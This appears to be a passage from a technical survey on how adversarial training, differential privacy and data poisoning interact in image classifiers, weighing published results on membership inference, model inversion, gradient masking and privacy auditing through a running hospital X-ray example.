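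The verifiable defences had more mixed results. On Yale Face, one of them raised the attacker's advantage to 52.1%, about 4.5 times the figure for ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, none of them increased leakage. Those models correctly classified only 75% to 90% of their own training images, so they had not fitted individual records closely enough to expose them. When Song and colleagues used one of these defences to train a smaller network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the network could fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. The attack's accuracy fell again at larger perturbation budgets, where the network fitted the training data less closely.

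Later summaries tend to omit this exception. Cresswell writes that all six defences increased the success of membership inference, which is true for Yale Face but not for Fashion-MNIST. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, describes a broad trade-off across both empirical and certified defences. The Fashion-MNIST result suggests a narrower claim, that a defence leaks more when it makes the model fit its training records more closely.

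### When robust training overfits less

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, asked whether adversarial training always widens the gap, and calculated the answer in a simple setting. Each of $d$ features equals $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier is linear, and each weight is either $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$.

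To choose a feature's weight, ordinary training multiplies the feature by the label in each of the $n$ training records, averages the results and takes the sign. This average has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If it is likely to land close to zero, chance differences between training sets can decide the sign, and the classifier ends up fitting its own sample better than new data. Adversarial training shrinks the average towards zero by $r$ before taking the sign. In effect, it moves the critical value from zero to $r$. Hayes measures overfitting by the loss gap $G$, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data:

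$$G_{\text{ordinary}}=K\,e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

$$G_{\text{robust}}=K\left(e^{-n(\mu-r)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-n(\mu+r)^2/2\sigma^2}-e^{-n\mu^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $K=d\gamma\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ in both.

When $r$ is smaller than $\mu$, the critical value moves closer to the true mean, so chance still matters at training-set sizes where it would otherwise be negligible. For $\mu=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.05$, the formulas give the following.

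| Training records | Robust gap divided by ordinary gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 42 |

The two gaps are equal at about 104 records. The robust model overfits slightly less than the ordinary model below that number and more above it. Increasing the data from 50 to 1,000 records shrinks the ordinary gap by a factor of about 500, but the robust gap by a factor of only about 12.

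Hayes also proves that at $r=2\mu$ the robust model overfits less at every training-set size. I would not lean on this case.

At that budget, a perturbation turns the average record of one class into the average record of the other, so no classifier could withstand it. With enough data, Hayes's formula gives every weight the wrong sign, and an exact solution to the same training problem would set every weight to zero. Hayes reports that test error fell to zero in simulations at this budget, which is hard to reconcile with either set of weights. A useless classifier can easily be private, so the result is little evidence about whether a useful one can be both private and robust.

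His experiments on real images avoid this problem by using the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. With 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training images, the robust networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell for both kinds of network, but it fell faster for ordinary ones, so the robust networks leaked more on the full dataset. A robust network trained on a hospital's 50,000 images would probably also leak more than an ordinary one.

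### Retesting with stronger attacks

Song et al. and Hayes both counted correct guesses, which left open whether their findings would hold at the low false-positive rates that Carlini et al. recommend. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) proposed a separate risk score for each record.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, applied the stricter test, LiRA, to adversarial training because they found that a simple confidence threshold was worst at identifying the records a model had memorised most. They trained 128 networks with each method and attacked ten of them.

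Their tests included two refinements of adversarial training. TRADES penalises the model when its predictions on the original and perturbed images differ. AWP perturbs the model's weights as well as the images during training, to make the trained model insensitive to small changes in its weights. The table's train–test gap is the difference between clean accuracy on training images and on new ones, calculated from their results.

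| Dataset | Training | Train–test gap | Accuracy under evasion attack | Members caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 7.2 points | 0% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 10.6 points | 45.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 11.4 points | 48.8% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 16.2 points | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 17.0 points | 38.8% | 23.8% |
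| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 29.7 points | 0% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 30.9 points | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 44.6 points | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 49.0 points | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 48.2 points | 16.9% | 68.6% |

The 2019 finding therefore holds under the better test. If one candidate in a hundred is a member of the training set, the CIFAR-10 figures imply that about 45% of the attacker's claims of membership are correct against the ordinary model, and about 71% against the model with standard adversarial training.

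But the most robust models did not leak the most. Standard adversarial training leaked the most of the four methods on both datasets, and it was also the least robust, except on SVHN, where AWP was slightly less robust. Leakage followed the train–test gap much more closely than it followed robustness. Li and colleagues play down the gap because its correlation with leakage was only 0.22 across data-augmentation methods on CIFAR-10. The link looks much stronger among the adversarially trained models, but this comparison covers only four methods on two datasets, and the AWP result on CIFAR-10 varied by about 3.5 points between target models. None of the robust models leaked less than its ordinarily trained counterpart.

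Adversarial training also changes who is at risk. In ordinary models, unusual records are the easiest to identify. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training made a typical CIFAR-100 picture of a raccoon much easier to identify, but made little difference to an unusual picture of a camel, which was already exposed. For the hospital, this suggests that patients with unremarkable X-rays would lose the most privacy, because patients with rare tumours had little privacy even without adversarial training.

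### Closing the gap

If overfitting causes most of the leakage, methods that reduce it should improve both privacy and robustness. Song and colleagues tried one that trains the model to produce similar output distributions for original and perturbed images. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy under evasion attack from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut the accuracy of the perturbed-image membership attack from 64.5% to 51.5%. This was below the ordinary network's 57.1%, so the robust model was more private on this measure, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower. On Yale Face, the method made less difference to privacy, and the attacker's advantage remained more than twice that for ordinary training.

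Early stopping is simpler. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps reducing the error on perturbed training images but increases it on perturbed test images. Going back to an earlier version of one CIFAR-10 model lowered its robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. The paper did not measure leakage, but stopping early limits the gap between training and test error that the membership attacks exploit, so the hospital has good reason to try it and then run LiRA on the result.

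Extra data should help too, but Hayes's results suggest that a robust model may still expose more about its training data than an ordinary one. The hospital would also need to protect the patients who supplied the extra images.

Song and colleagues found that their attacks became less accurate when they made the model's reported confidence less extreme, which can be done without retraining the model. This does not change which class the model chooses, so an attack based on distance to the decision boundary could still work. In *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) infer membership from the number of steps needed to turn an image into an adversarial example, and report strong results with and without access to the model's internals. DP would limit membership inference whatever signal the attacker used, though it can also affect robustness.

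### Leakage from robust features

Removing the train–test gap would not prevent every kind of leakage. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a model's weights searches for an image that the model strongly associates with a particular class. In a face recognition model where each class is a person, the search may produce a recognisable likeness of that person. This does not require the model to treat training photographs differently from new ones.

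Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that adversarially trained models leak training data because of the features that make them robust. A robust model relies on large, stable patterns, such as the shape of a face, that a person would also recognise in a reconstruction. If a model relies on faint patterns instead, the reconstructed image means little to a human viewer. Across several existing defences against inversion, accuracy under evasion attack closely predicted the success of reconstruction ($R^2=0.95$). Each percentage point of protection came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the perturbation.

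They then tested the explanation by reversing adversarial training, so that a face classifier learned to avoid robust features. The share of reconstructions that a separate model matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed the features deliberately. It shows that making a model less robust than usual can make faces harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't directly show that making a model more robust makes them easier to reconstruct.

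Another of their experiments separates this leakage from memorisation. They shuffled the labels of a face dataset, so that a network could fit them only by memorising each photograph. The network gave 99.6% of its training images their shuffled labels, but inversion failed. Membership inference should still be easy, because the network would almost never give a new photograph its randomly assigned label. A model can therefore resist reconstruction and still reveal whose records it was trained on.

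How much this matters depends on what the classes represent. Inverting the hospital's classifier would probably produce a generic picture of a tumour, and Strobel and Shokri do not count learning such a general pattern as a privacy violation. In a face recognition system, each class is a person, so its general pattern is that person's face. Early stopping offers only partial protection in this case. When Torp and colleagues applied it to an ordinary face classifier, successful reconstructions fell from 88% to 63%, and test accuracy from 95.8% to 91.7%.

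## How private training affects resistance to adversarial examples

A hospital that trains a classifier with DP-SGD to protect its patients' privacy may also want the classifier to withstand altered X-rays, so the hospital needs to know how DP-SGD affects evasion robustness. DP-SGD and randomised smoothing both use Gaussian noise, but the same noise can't serve both purposes because DP-SGD adds it to gradients during training, while randomised smoothing adds it to the model's inputs.

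### Noise on gradients and noise on inputs

The underlying mathematics is the same. Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, start with any randomised procedure $M$ and any way of measuring the distance $d$ between its inputs. They call $M$ private if nearby inputs produce similar distributions of outputs:

$$d(x,x')\le \alpha\;\Rightarrow\; D_\lambda\big(M(x),M(x')\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

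Here $D_\lambda$ is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The condition is a form of DP when $x$ is a dataset, $d$ is the number of records that differ and $M$ is the training procedure. It also describes evasion robustness when $x$ is a single image, $d$ is the size of a perturbation and $M$ is a classifier that adds noise before outputting a prediction.

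Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this connection in PixelDP, which treats an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, restate how it works. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score for class $k$, between 0 and 1, and let $\mathbb E$ denote the average over the noise. If the noise is large enough, every perturbation $\eta$ within the budget satisfies

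$$\mathbb E f_k(x)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E f_k(x+\eta)+\delta .$$

An attacker can therefore divide the leading class's score by about $e^{\varepsilon}$ at most, and multiply a rival's score by about $e^{\varepsilon}$ at most. The leading class $k$ provably stays ahead if

$$\mathbb E f_k(x)\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb E f_i(x)+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

With two classes and $\delta=0$, the average tumour score must exceed 73% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 88% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 98% at $\varepsilon=2$ to certify the prediction. The later smoothing formula certifies a larger radius from the same noise. In the earlier example it gave a radius of 0.64, while the PixelDP argument with the classical formula for Gaussian noise gives about 0.2.

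A differential privacy guarantee does not imply robustness to adversarial examples, or vice versa. If a hospital trains an X-ray classifier with DP-SGD, the noise is added during training, and the finished classifier has fixed weights. The privacy guarantee limits how much any one patient's X-ray can influence the classifier that training produces. It does not limit how differently that classifier treats two slightly different versions of the same X-ray. For example, a network with random weights chosen without looking at the data has $\varepsilon=0$, yet a tiny perturbation may still change its prediction.

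Adding noise to inputs, in turn, does not protect the training data. The hospital could take a classifier that has memorised many of its patients and add noise to every new X-ray. This would certify some predictions as robust, but the weights would still contain whatever the classifier had memorised. Phan and colleagues state that PixelDP does not protect the training data.

### Attacks on privately trained networks

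The first experiments suggested that DP-SGD made networks easier to fool, although in principle it could leave evasion robustness unchanged. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST without DP-SGD and with it, at an $\varepsilon$ below 5. On clean images, the ordinary network scored 99.1% and the private one 96.5%. When an attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, accuracy fell to 80.4% for the ordinary network and 60.9% for the private one. The attack thus caused errors on about 19% of the images that the ordinary network had classified correctly, and about 37% of those that the private network had.

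The private network's decision boundary also curved more sharply and was about 15% closer to the average test image (about 11% closer on CIFAR-10). The private network also lost more accuracy when images changed without an attacker. Simulated fog reduced the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 91.6% and the private network's to 27.0%, and a change in brightness reduced them to 96.7% and 27.6%. A hospital that trains privately should therefore test its classifier on images from other scanners, even if it expects no attack.

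In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) varied the noise multiplier $\sigma$ and the clipping length $C$ separately. They attacked only images that each network had classified correctly, so lower clean accuracy could not explain the differences. The table shows the attack's success rate on MNIST with a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 1.

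| Training | LeNet | Custom network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| $C=1$, no noise | 38.0% | 19.5% |
| $C=1$, $\sigma=1.3$ | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| $C=1$, $\sigma=3$ | 40.9% | 26.0% |
| $C=10$, no noise | 41.2% | 17.0% |
| $C=10$, $\sigma=1.3$ | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| $C=10$, $\sigma=3$ | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Combining noise with a large clipping length $C$ gave the worst results, because the noise that DP-SGD adds has standard deviation $\sigma C$. The privacy guarantee depends on $\sigma$ but not on $C$. The two custom networks with $\sigma=1.3$ are therefore equally private, yet the attack succeeded on 22% of images against one and 87% against the other.

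The effect of clipping alone is less clear. It made little difference to the custom network but made LeNet easier to fool, although with a perturbation twice as large, the clipped LeNet was slightly harder to fool than the ordinary one. Tursynbek and colleagues had tried to isolate clipping by reducing $C$ while keeping the noise constant, and found that the network became less robust. However, reducing $C$ also shrinks the gradients relative to the noise, so the result does not show that clipping was responsible.

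### Uninformative gradients

Tursynbek and colleagues found one apparent exception. When the clipping length $C$ was large, accuracy under a simple one-step attack levelled off as the perturbation grew, and the plateau was higher for larger $C$. They took this as a sign that DP could sometimes improve robustness.

Boenisch and colleagues offer gradient masking as a less encouraging explanation. Most evasion attacks use the gradient to decide how to change the image. In the networks with masked gradients, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large, so they were of little use for choosing those changes. Adversarial examples still existed, but these attacks could not find them.

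The Boundary Attack can check whether masked gradients make a private network seem more robust than it is, because it needs only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. Against one private network with masked gradients, it succeeded on 95.3% of images at $\ell_2$ size 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. A gradient-based attack needed a perturbation of 1.34 to fool the same private network on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary one, so the private network would have seemed more robust if judged by that attack alone.

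Cresswell mistakenly reports this increase from 19% to 95% as a rise in the success of membership inference, but the original figures measure evasion. Membership inference could not reach 95% against the private network, which had an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 by the usual accounting. That limits correct guesses to about 73% when members and non-members are equally likely. The 95% evasion figure isn't typical of private training, because Boenisch and colleagues chose the network's settings to demonstrate gradient masking.

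They list several warning signs that a hospital could look for in its own tests:

- More attack steps or larger perturbations stop increasing the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- An attack that sees only the answers does better than one that uses gradients.

Keeping a privately trained network's weights secret may not protect it much from adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made on privately trained networks with small clipping norms worked better against other privately trained networks than examples made on an ordinary network did. An attacker could therefore privately train a network on similar data and use it to prepare the attack.

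### Better settings and pretrained features

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier researchers mistook the effects of badly chosen settings for effects of differential privacy. They started with a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and trained only its last layer privately on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon=2$. The learning rate, which scales each training update, greatly affected accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 2/255, though it does not affect the privacy guarantee.

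| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |

A hospital that tuned its private classifier only for clean accuracy would choose the setting in the last row. Compared with the 1/64 setting, its accuracy would be about 3 points higher on clean images but 54 points lower under attack.

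These results may be more consistent with those of Boenisch and colleagues than they first appear. The noise in each DP-SGD update is proportional to the learning rate times the clipping norm $C$, so when Boenisch and colleagues raised $C$ from 1 to 10 at a fixed learning rate, they made the noise in every update ten times as large. In both papers, larger noisy updates could make a model much easier to fool without making it any more private. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because higher learning rates also reduced robustness in Bu and Zhang's non-private models.

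The best private setting in the table was slightly more robust than the best ordinary one, which reached 79.6% accuracy under attack and 94.3% on clean images. Bu and Zhang support this with a theorem about a linear classifier for two classes, one more spread out than the other. Its weights are fixed, so training moves the boundary only by changing the intercept. Without clipping, the more spread-out class has larger total gradients and moves the boundary towards the position that is best for clean accuracy. If clipping makes every gradient the same length, the boundary can end up in a more robust position.

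The theorem proves that the private classifier is more robust if its intercept lies between the most accurate one and the most robust one. It does not prove that private training will produce such an intercept. Bu and Zhang support that claim with the argument about clipping, which leaves out the noise, and with a simulation at $\varepsilon=15$. The hospital could also get the benefit without DP, because it comes from clipping.

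Bu and Zhang's results for CelebA, a set of face photographs, are less encouraging. They trained all the layers of two pretrained networks to recognise smiles, without searching carefully for robust settings. When an attack could change each pixel by 2/255, a private ResNet18 had an accuracy of 1.3% at $\varepsilon=2$ and the ordinary version 1.2%. They conclude that private networks are almost as robust as ordinary ones, but here both networks have almost no robustness to this attack. The difference was clearer under their $\ell_2$ attack, which reduced the private network's accuracy from 80.1% to 47.0% and the ordinary one's from 91.9% to 66.9%. The private network lost more accuracy even though it started lower.

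DP-SGD therefore does not have to reduce robustness, but the best evidence comes from models that learned only a last layer on top of public features. Cresswell's 2025 survey still describes private models as generally less robust. The hospital would need to test against attacks when tuning its settings. It should also count the tuning runs in its privacy budget, because choosing settings by their results on patient data reveals a little about that data.

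### Training for both at once

The hospital could combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. The simplest version perturbs each X-ray in a random batch to increase the current model's error, then applies DP-SGD's usual clipping and noise to the gradients computed on the perturbed X-rays.

Training on adversarially perturbed X-rays with DP-SGD has the same privacy guarantee as ordinary DP-SGD, as long as each perturbation depends only on its own X-ray and the current weights. Clipping still limits what one patient's X-ray adds to the gradient sum to a norm of at most $C$, and the current weights come from earlier private steps.

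This argument fails for two common variations. If the hospital trains on both the original and the perturbed copy and clips their gradients separately, one patient can add $2C$ to the sum, so the hospital would need twice the noise for the same $\varepsilon$. With ten versions of each X-ray, it would need ten times the noise. It can avoid this by averaging the gradients of all versions of an X-ray and clipping the average. The problem is worse if the hospital computes one perturbation for a whole batch, or if the network rescales each image using statistics from the others. One patient's X-ray can then affect every gradient in the sum, and clipping no longer limits that patient's influence to $C$.

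Phan and colleagues avoid repeated access to the private images by adding noise to the data before training. They divide the data into fixed, non-overlapping batches and add noise to the images and to the network's first hidden layer. They then make the adversarial copies from the noisy images, using the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. They add separate noise to the part of the training objective that uses the true labels. Because training reuses the same noisy data, the privacy loss does not grow with the number of steps. They also use the noise to certify predictions, so one mechanism serves both privacy and robustness, although each guarantee needs its own proof.

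The privacy proof needs checking because the algorithm as printed seems to add the same noise vector to every image. If so, subtracting one noisy image from another would cancel the noise and reveal the exact difference between the originals. Each image needs independent noise to prevent this.

On MNIST, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, the method was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for an earlier combination of PixelDP and DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack averaged 45.3%, compared with 29.1% for the earlier method. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by only about 5 points as the allowed change per pixel grew from about 6 grey levels to about 64, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. All four attacks used gradients, so they can't rule it out. The reported certified accuracy of 42.6% does not depend on the choice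 of attack, but it is valid only if the certification proof is correct.

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, analyse the cost of the simple combination for a linear classifier. They assume that a straight boundary separates the two classes with margin $\gamma$, the distance from the boundary to the nearest record. With learning rate $\alpha$, $d$ features, perturbation budget $r$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the main terms of their bound after $t$ steps are

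$$\text{adversarial training loss}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\alpha t}\left(\frac{\log t}{\gamma-r}\right)^2+\alpha\, d\,\sigma^2 .$$

The first term shows the effect of robustness. A perturbation budget of half the margin quadruples it, but it still shrinks with further training. The second term comes from the privacy noise and grows with the number of features. Further training at the same learning rate does not reduce it. The two effects roughly add up, with no extra penalty in the bound for combining them.

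This is an upper bound on the loss, and Hayes and colleagues do not claim that it is tight. It guarantees that joint training on such data does at least this well, but it doesn't prove that combining the protections must worsen performance.

In the MNIST experiment, combining adversarial training with DP-SGD reduced clean accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Accuracy was 99.0% with ordinary training, 99.2% with adversarial training, 96.1% with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=3.8$, and 94.4% with both. If the separate effects had added up, the last figure would have been about 96.3%. Adversarial training also improved robustness less when training was private, and this shortfall was larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

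Bu and Zhang report smaller losses with pretrained features. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for attacks that could change each pixel by 4/255 or 8/255.

| Training of the last layer | Clean | Under attack, 4/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.3% | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% |
| Private ($\varepsilon=2$), tuned for clean accuracy | 92.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
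| Private ($\varepsilon=2$), tuned for robustness | 89.7% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Private ($\varepsilon=2$) and adversarial | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Private ($\varepsilon=8$) and adversarial | 91.7% | 78.6% | 57.8% |

With careful tuning, the private model withstood attacks better than an ordinary model, but not better than an adversarially trained one. Adding DP at $\varepsilon=2$ to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3 points on clean images, 7.5 points under the weaker attack and 13 under the stronger one. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 8 recovered only 3 to 4 points under attack. The attacks that Bu and Zhang list all use gradients, so the Boundary Attack, which does not, would be a useful further test. But gradient masking seems less likely here because accuracy kept falling as the perturbation grew, reaching 8% for the private, adversarially trained model at 16/255.

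## How far differential privacy limits data poisoning

DP-SGD limits the influence of each training record, so it gives some robustness to poisoning as well as privacy, but it does little against evasion attacks, which leave the training records unchanged. If adding one X-ray barely changes the trained classifier, a technician who adds one poisoned X-ray can barely change it either. This protection weakens quickly as the technician adds more poisoned X-rays.

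### The group bound

Let $D_0$ be the clean training set, and let $D_1, D_2,\dots,D_k$ be the sets that result from adding poisoned records one at a time. Let $S$ contain all the trained models that would please the attacker, such as those that classify a certain patient's tumour as healthy. With $\delta=0$, the definition of DP applies to each step, and the steps multiply:

$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_{k-1})\in S]\;\le\;\dots\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S].$$

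With $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten poisoned records can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^1$, so a probability of 1% can rise to at most about 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't limit the probability at all.

A positive $\delta$ weakens the guarantee further, because every added record contributes another $\delta$ and the later steps multiply it:

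$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

The last column of the table shows how far this extra term alone could raise an outcome that never occurs with clean data.

| ε | Poisoned records | $e^{k\varepsilon}$ | Ceiling for a 1% outcome, δ = 0 | Ceiling for a 0% outcome, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.002% |
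| 0.1 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 21% |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 1.3% |

These figures are for added records. Altering an existing record amounts to removing it and adding another, so it counts as two changes under this report's definition of DP. (Some papers define DP by replacement, in which case it counts as one.)

The technician in the hospital example contributed a few hundred images. If 300 of them were poisoned, the hospital would need $\varepsilon=1/300$ to keep the factor at 2.7. By the earlier estimate for a network with a million parameters, the noise in each training step would then be about 700 times as long as the longest possible gradient, and the classifier would learn nothing. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of it, because the required $\varepsilon$ shrinks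 in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

The bound also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger has little effect on a classifier trained on clean data. If a mark in the corner already confuses the clean classifier, the probability that the bound multiplies is already large. The bound holds for any kind of model, including language models, provided that a trusted party adds the noise. Under local differential privacy, where participants add the noise themselves, stronger privacy makes poisoning easier.

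### Attacks with enough records

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the group bound into a statement about the attacker's costs. Let $C\ge 0$ measure how far a trained model is from what the attacker wants, and let $J$ be its average over the randomness of training. With $\delta=0$, changing $k$ records can't reduce the average below

$$J(D_k)\;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D_0).$$

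To cut the cost by a factor of $\tau$, the attacker must therefore change at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ records. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, halving the cost takes at least 7 records and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. At $\varepsilon=1$, these minimums fall to 1 and 3. The attacker cannot bring the cost to zero when $\delta=0$, but the weaker guarantee with $\delta>0$ doesn't rule this out.

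Ma and colleagues then attacked two kinds of private learner. One adds a random term to the training objective, and the other trains normally and adds noise to the finished weights. They selected which records to alter and adjusted them by gradient descent. On an artificial dataset of 317 records with $\varepsilon=0.1$, altering ten records made little progress towards the attacker's goals, but the attacks became steadily more effective as the number of altered records rose from 20 to 100.

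Another experiment used a medical dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, again at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The goal was to make the model classify a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal, and the attack succeeded against both learners. It could poison up to 100 records, almost a third of the data, so the theory offered no protection. The result is still a warning, because $\varepsilon=0.1$ is a far stricter privacy setting than most deployed systems use.

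The attacks did less damage than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The bound relies only on the DP property, so analyzing the particular learner might give a tighter one. Their attacks may also have been too weak. The difference matters to the hospital because, if the attacks were too weak, stronger ones could do more damage.

### Clipping and noise as a practical defence

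In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) asked whether DP-SGD's clipping and noise stop actual attacks, regardless of the guarantee. They found that poisoned records tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean records and point in different directions. They use the term "gradient shaping" for any defence that reduces these differences during training. Clipping reduces the difference in size, and noise makes it harder for several poisoned gradients to push the model in the same direction.

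One of their attacks used a single poisoned record with a correct-looking label to make the model misclassify one chosen test record. The attacker added it when the owner retrained an existing model. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, the attack worked on 47% of targets with ordinary retraining and 9% with strong clipping. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

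Some of these settings used so little noise that the privacy guarantee was trivial. The protection came from clipping, which does not produce a finite $\varepsilon$ by itself. An owner who cares only about poisoning might therefore get some protection without adding the noise that a meaningful privacy guarantee requires.

An attacker with several poisoned records could get around clipping. Clipping limits each poisoned gradient to length $C$, but ten that point the same way can still add up to $10C$. On Purchase-100, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping length. The average number of poisoned records needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4, but someone who supplies training data could easily add that many. Enough noise reduced the success rate to 7% for a linear model and 0% for a small neural network, but the models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, respectively.

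Hong and colleagues also tested two attacks on overall accuracy, using a linear model that classified images as dresses or coats. When they added randomly mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data, accuracy fell by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with it. A stronger attack added the same number of records but used thousands of copies of three images. Clipping did not help against it, and one setting increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because anyone who looked at the data would notice thousands of identical coats. Removing duplicates would probably stop it, but perhaps not a version that varied the images slightly.

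The setting that blunts a poisoned image also has the cost described earlier, slower learning from the hospital's rare tumours.

### Measuring privacy with poison

The group bound can also be read backwards. If a few poisoned records change the trained model more than $e^{k\varepsilon}$ allows, the training procedure does not have the claimed $\varepsilon$. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this to measure how much privacy DP-SGD loses in practice:

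1. They took a dataset and made a second version with $k$ poisoned records.
2. They trained 500 models on each version, with fresh randomness every time.
3. They chose a test for whether a model had seen the poison, and counted how often each group of models triggered it.
4. From the two rates, $p_1$ with poison and $p_0$ without, they calculated $\ln(p_1/p_0)/k$, after adjusting both rates for sampling error.

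For example, if the test flags 60% of the models trained with one poisoned record and 30% of those trained without it, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

Ordinary backdoors gave weak measurements because clipping reduced their effect. Jagielski and colleagues designed poisoned records whose gradients remained distinguishable from those of normal records even after clipping. The table shows their results for a small neural network on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, taking the highest of three clipping lengths.

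| Proven ε | Measured, fixed starting weights | Measured, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.43 | 0.72 |

A measured $\varepsilon$ cannot be used in the group bound, because it is only a lower limit and a defence needs an upper one. At a proven $\varepsilon$ of 1, ten poisoned records could multiply the probability of an outcome by 22,000. Substituting a measured value of 0.15 would wrongly reduce that factor to 4.5.

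Part of the gap exists because the analysis is loose. The group bound assumes that every poisoned record changes the probability of the same outcome by the full factor, which real records rarely do. The usual accounting for DP-SGD also covers the model at every step of training, whereas a poisoner cares only about the final model. It leaves out the randomness of the starting weights, which seems to have hidden much of the poison's effect in the last column.

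Weak attacks caused the rest of the gap, and later work has narrowed it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) showed how to get much tighter measurements from few training runs by using knowledge of how DP-SGD adds noise. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, needed only the finished model's outputs. At a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10, they measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, and about 7 on 1,000-record samples of each.

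They did this by choosing the worst starting weights they could find, which is fair because the differential privacy proof holds for any starting weights. This may also be realistic, since a hospital that downloads a pretrained network lets someone else choose the starting weights.

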